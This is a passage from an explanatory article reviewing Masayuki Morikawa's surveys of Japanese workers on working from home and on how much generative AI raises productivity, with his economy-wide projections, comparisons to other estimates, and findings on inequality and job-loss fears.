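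The two worker figures also allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. If 19% of hours were about 35% less productive, total output would be about 7% lower than if everyone had worked the same hours at their usual workplace. This estimate leaves out the commuting time people saved and the infections they avoided.

The average also depends on who works from home. *Working from home and productivity under the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of four Japanese manufacturers, points out that the government only requested working from home and that many firms left the decision to individual workplaces. People who expected to work well at home may have been more likely to do it.

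Morikawa found that people who had started working from home only after the pandemic began rated their productivity at home lower than those who had done it before. The experienced group may have learned how to work well at home, or may have been better suited to it from the start. Changes in the average over time can also reflect either learning or selection. If one worker rates her productivity at home at 90% and another at 50%, the average is 70%. When the second goes back to the office, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has become more productive. A panel survey can separate learning from selection. Morikawa later studied changes in home-working productivity in papers that his CV lists for 2023 and 2024, and he met the same problem again when he asked workers how much more efficient AI had made them.

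## Surveys on artificial intelligence, productivity and jobs

Morikawa began surveying people about AI several years before ChatGPT, when most could say only what they expected of it. His first paper on AI, published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2017, used a survey of Japanese firms about the likely impact of AI and robots. The results suggested that AI and well-educated employees complement each other. He also surveyed workers that year about their fear of losing their jobs to the technology.

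In Morikawa's early 2019 survey of firms with at least 50 employees, 3.1% used AI and 43.1% said they wanted to. Many expected it to reduce their workforce. The share using AI rose to 7.8% in 2021 and 10.0% in 2023, according to a January 2025 paper for JSPMI in which he reviewed his earlier surveys.

### Counting the users

In September 2023, Morikawa surveyed 13,150 workers and found that 5.8% used AI at work. He asked these users to compare their work with and without AI, much as he had asked home workers to compare home with the office. In a 2024 column for JSPMI, he reported that they estimated an average productivity gain of 21.8%. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Productivity of Japanese Firms and Workers* (2024), he wrote that a gain of this size suggested AI could have a fairly large effect. But the average was hard to interpret because some workers might use AI all day and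 others for only one email a week.

In October 2024 Morikawa surveyed the same people again and asked how much of their work they did with AI. Of the 8,269 respondents who were still working, 8.3% used it, as he reported in *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity* (2024). In a November 2025 survey of 5,680 workers, 22.3% used it.

These figures do not form a consistent series. The 2023 and October 2024 surveys were part of Morikawa's research at RIETI and followed the same people, while JSPMI ran the 2025 survey with a new sample. Using an earlier JSPMI survey, from November 2024, Morikawa found that 11.7% of 6,947 workers used AI, compared with 8.3% in the RIETI survey a month before. A third of the JSPMI respondents worked in the machine industry, where AI use is common. Weighting them by their actual share of the workforce, about 6%, lowers the result to about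 9.9%, still above 8.3%.

JSPMI surveyed the same 1,609 machine-industry workers in November 2024 and November 2025, and the share using AI rose from 14.4% to 34.2%. Morikawa analysed this panel in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026).

### From one worker to the whole economy

Morikawa estimates AI's effect on productivity from three survey answers: whether a person uses AI at work, what percentage of their tasks they do with it, and how much more efficient it makes those tasks. Someone who does 30% of their tasks with AI, and does them 20% more efficiently, is 6% more productive overall. He averages this gain over all AI users and multiplies the result by the share of workers who use AI.

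In November 2025, 22.3% of workers used AI, and their productivity was 6.2% higher on average as a result, so labour productivity in the whole economy was about 1.4% higher than it would have been without AI. This is the total gain since people began using AI, not a yearly growth rate.

| Survey | AI users | AI task share | Efficiency gain | Gain over a user's whole job | Gain over all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
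| All industries, October 2024 | 8.3% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| All industries, November 2025 | 22.3% | 15.9% | 24.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Machine industry, November 2024 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 21.0% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Machine industry, November 2025 | 34.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Multiplying the two averages for 2025, 15.9% and 24.4%, gives 3.9%, which understates the average gain because people who use AI for more of their work also tend to gain more on each task. Suppose one user does 30% of her tasks with AI and gains 40% on them, while another does 2% of his with AI and gains 10%. Their gains over the whole job are 12% and 0.2%, an average of 6.1%, but multiplying their average task share (16%) by their average efficiency gain (25%) gives only 4%.

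A few heavy users account for much of the total gain. The median gain in 2025 was 1.5%, according to February 2026 slides published by RIETI, and about half of users gained 1% or less. About two-thirds of users used AI for no more than a tenth of their work. The mean is still the right figure for the whole economy because heavy users' output counts too, but a few exaggerated answers could raise it substantially.

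The calculation also gives every worker equal weight. When Morikawa weighted the October 2024 answers by annual earnings, the gain rose from 0.46% to 0.58%, because well-paid people use AI more. He prefers the weighted figure for estimating the effect on the value of output.

### Why new users gain less

In the October 2024 survey, AI raised productivity across all their work by 4.4% for people who had started using it within the past year, compared with 7.9% for those who had used it longer. Morikawa concluded that AI had spread first to the jobs where it helps most and was now reaching jobs where it helps less. If that continued, each new group of users would add less to productivity than the one before.

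Results from the machine-industry panel were more hopeful. New users again gained less, 1.9% on average, but the gain among people who used AI in both years rose from 5.3% to 6.0%. They used AI for a larger share of their tasks (17.6%, up from 13.3%) and reported a larger efficiency gain on those tasks (25.6%, up from 21.1%). Morikawa now saw both selection and learning as factors, and the same two effects may explain why experienced home workers rated their productivity higher. He had already cited selection in 2024, and the panel added evidence that a new user's small gain may grow.

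People who stopped using AI between the two surveys had gained only 1.7% in 2024, so selection affects who keeps using AI as well as who starts. The evidence for learning is weaker. AI tools improved between the surveys, so workers could have gained more from them without learning anything. The continuing users were also only about 12% of the panel, or roughly 200 people.

### The projection of 0.3 points a year

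Morikawa projected that AI would add between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity in the machine industry. Of the industry's workers, 18.5% did not use AI but expected to start within five years. They would add about 0.12 points a year if they gained as much as current users, or 0.07 points if they gained only as much as recent starters. Morikawa also assumed that existing users' gains would keep rising by 0.7 points a year, as they had among continuing users. Existing users are 34.2% of the workforce, so this would add about 0.25 points a year.

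For the larger part, Morikawa applied a single year's change among continuing users to all users, although nearly two-thirds of them had only just started. He calls the result a mechanical calculation that relies heavily on a linear trend and workers' own assessments.

Morikawa projects that AI will add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the whole economy over the next several years. He thinks AI was already adding about 0.2 points a year, so he expects growth to accelerate by only about 0.1 points. If productivity is already growing by 0.5% a year, for example, growth would rise to 0.6%, not 0.8%.

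The 0.1 figure is probably the least certain number in the projection. At 0.2 points a year, a gain of 1.4% would have taken seven years, yet Morikawa's estimates rose from about 0.5% to 1.4% in little more than a year. Taken literally, those estimates mean AI added 0.9 points in that time, so a gain of 0.3 points a year would be a slowdown. The two surveys had different samples, which may explain part of the jump, but even in the machine-industry panel the one-year rise was 0.4 points, at the top of the projected range.

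### The extra from research

AI can raise productivity by saving time on existing work, but the gains could be larger if it also helps firms invent better products. Research and development (R&D) is the most common use of AI in Morikawa's surveys. In the machine industry, 40.4% of AI users applied it to R&D in 2025.

His published figures for this extra gain look inconsistent. The February 2026 slides give 0.6 percentage points a year. In an April column for the *Nikkei*, *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?*, he put it at about 0.1. The larger figure comes from a December 2025 paper on the machine industry, in which Morikawa multiplied three numbers:

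R&D as a share of value added (20%) × return on R&D (30%) × improvement in that return from AI (10%) = 0.6%

The slides are about national growth but do not make clear that the 0.6-point figure applies to the research-heavy machine industry. Japan as a whole spends about 3.5% of GDP on R&D, which gives about 0.1 points in the same formula. This is very likely the source of the difference, although Morikawa did not explain the calculation in the column. In July 2026 he assumed that AI would improve the return by 20% instead of 10%, which doubled the machine-industry figure to 1.2 points.

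All these results depend on the assumed improvement, for which he offers no evidence. He calls the 0.6 a "guestimate". In the column he added the 0.1 points from R&D to the 0.1 points of acceleration and concluded that AI could speed up Japan's productivity growth by about 0.2 points a year, which would be a large change given how slowly it grows.

### Can workers judge their own gains?

The method's most obvious weakness is that it does not measure output. Morikawa accepts that errors are inevitable but argues that comparing users with non-users would be worse. In the November 2024 survey, AI users earned 47% more than non-users, so such a comparison would credit AI with advantages its users already had. He instead asks users to compare their own work with and without AI. This handles selection bias well, but users who enjoy a new tool may still overrate it.

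In experiments Morikawa cites, AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% and of taxi drivers by 5%, and it cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40%. His average of about 24% for tasks done with AI falls within that range, which gives it some support, although the experiments cover only a few kinds of work.

Respondents may also understand the questions differently. Someone who finishes an hour's work in half an hour is 100% more efficient but may well answer "50%". In 2023 Morikawa asked about the efficiency of people's work in general, and in 2025 only about the tasks they did with AI, yet the averages were close, at 21.8% and 24.4%. Perhaps some people interpret both questions the same way. If they answer for their whole job, multiplying by the task share understates their gain.

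His robot surveys suggest how much the answers can vary by chance. He asks workers how much of the work at their workplace involves robots, and how many fewer people are needed as a result. In November 2024 he estimated that robots had raised labour productivity across the economy by about 1.1%, twice his estimate for AI at the time. In the machine-industry panel, the estimate for robots fell from 2.3% to 1.8% in a year. Morikawa doubts that the real effect shrank, and suggests measurement error and changes in people's jobs as explanations. The estimate for AI rose by as much over the same year, but that rise is more believable because over 80% of it came from more people using AI, and people can report whether they use AI more reliably than they can estimate a percentage gain.

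The samples come from Rakuten Insight, a survey company with more than two million registered members. People who sign up for online surveys may be keener on AI than other workers. Morikawa matches his national samples to official statistics by sex and age, and he weights the machine-industry panel by sex, age and type of machinery. But the panel included only 14 people in their twenties to represent 15.5% of the industry's workers, so each of their answers counted about 17 times as much as an average one. Toda (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan*, describes a more carefully designed online survey, for which a government-linked labour institute filled quotas for 2,200 combinations of occupation, type of employment, sex, age and region.

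The results also leave out the cost of AI, so Morikawa presents them as effects on labour productivity. He estimates a smaller effect on total factor productivity, about 0.2 points a year instead of 0.3.

The most recent data are from November 2025, before much of the spread of AI agents, which carry out parts of a job on their own. The questionnaire may also measure agents' effects poorly, because it does not allow answers above 100% for efficiency gains. If an agent cuts the time a worker spends on a task from an hour to five minutes, her productivity on that task rises by 1,100%. The limit mattered little in 2025, when only 1.3% of AI users in the machine industry chose the maximum. Morikawa says that the technology is changing quickly and that surveys need to keep monitoring it.

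### Comparison with other estimates

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years, or under 0.1 points a year, though he stressed the "huge uncertainty". He multiplied the share of tasks AI is likely to affect by the cost savings found in experiments. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. OECD researchers estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points for Japan, so Morikawa's estimate of 0.2 is fairly cautious.

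His estimate of AI's effect on productivity so far is much harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's forecast. A 1.4% rise in labour productivity is equivalent to a rise of about 0.75% in total factor productivity, using the conversion from his 2024 paper. Japan would then have passed by the end of 2025 the total gain that Acemoglu forecast for the United States over ten years. This means that either Japanese workers overestimate their gains or Acemoglu's forecast was too low.

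A more recent Japanese forecast is higher than Morikawa's. In *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* ("How will the use of AI change Japan's economy?"), Tamura, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research, expect generative AI to add 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years. Their figure rises to 0.9 points when they include AI that does physical work, and to 1.5 if adoption also speeds up.

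Japan's Digital Agency surveyed government employees in 2026 about Gennai, the state's generative AI service. It estimated that users saved about 1.83 hours a week, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). Morikawa's average gain of 6.2% equals about 2.5 hours in a 40-hour week, which is reasonably close given how different the two groups are. Both surveys relied on users' impressions, so they could be wrong in the same direction.

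Estimates of the number of users differ more. In January 2026 the Japan Productivity Center, a foundation, surveyed 1,100 employees online for its *第18回「働く人の意識調査」* (2026), a regular survey of workers' attitudes. About 20% of workplaces had introduced AI, and the usage rate was about 60%. If that rate refers to people in those workplaces, about 12% of employees were using AI their employer had introduced, although others may have used it on their own. Using 12% instead of 22.3% would lower Morikawa's national estimate from 1.4% to about 0.7%.

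### Inequality and job loss

AI use is more common among workers with more education and higher incomes. In October 2024, 20.1% of workers with graduate degrees used it, compared with 4.2% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The share was 21.2% among people earning at least 10 million yen a year and 5.3% among those earning less than 5 million. The OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* also reports that high-income and high-skilled workers are more likely to use AI.

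Morikawa therefore thinks the spread of AI may increase inequality in the labour market as a whole, even though the experiments he cites found that less skilled workers gain most within a single type of work. In his own 2024 survey, the gains among users varied little with education or pay. AI could, for example, help a weak call-centre worker catch up with a strong one without helping a cleaner who never uses it.

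Morikawa considers fears of mass job losses among office workers premature. Even a fairly simple clerical job includes meetings and coordination with colleagues, and most AI users do only a small part of their work with it. He infers that these users spend the time they save on other tasks, so AI mainly complements workers instead of replacing them. His surveys offer only limited support for this, because a firm whose staff save time may hire fewer people, and the machine-industry panel leaves out anyone who lost their job or left the industry between the two surveys.

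More than 80% of the machine-industry workers in the 2025 survey wanted their workplace to use more AI and robots, including 12.8% who wanted a large increase. Support was about 90% among those who already used AI. Nearly three-quarters of workers reported a staff shortage, and support was also higher among them. Morikawa concludes that hopes of relieving labour shortages currently outweigh fears of being replaced.

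He did not ask these workers whether they feared for their own jobs, but he did ask workers across all industries in November 2024. Of these, 30.6% saw a risk of losing their job to AI or robots, and 30.4% expected lower pay. The results hardly differed between industries, so many machine-industry workers probably both want more automation and worry about it. Clerical and low-paid workers were the most likely to see these risks. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* describes a similar divide. Many Japanese workers, especially in high-skilled jobs, expect AI to create more work than it destroys, but among AI users with low incomes or non-regular jobs, fear of job loss is stronger than hope of new jobs.
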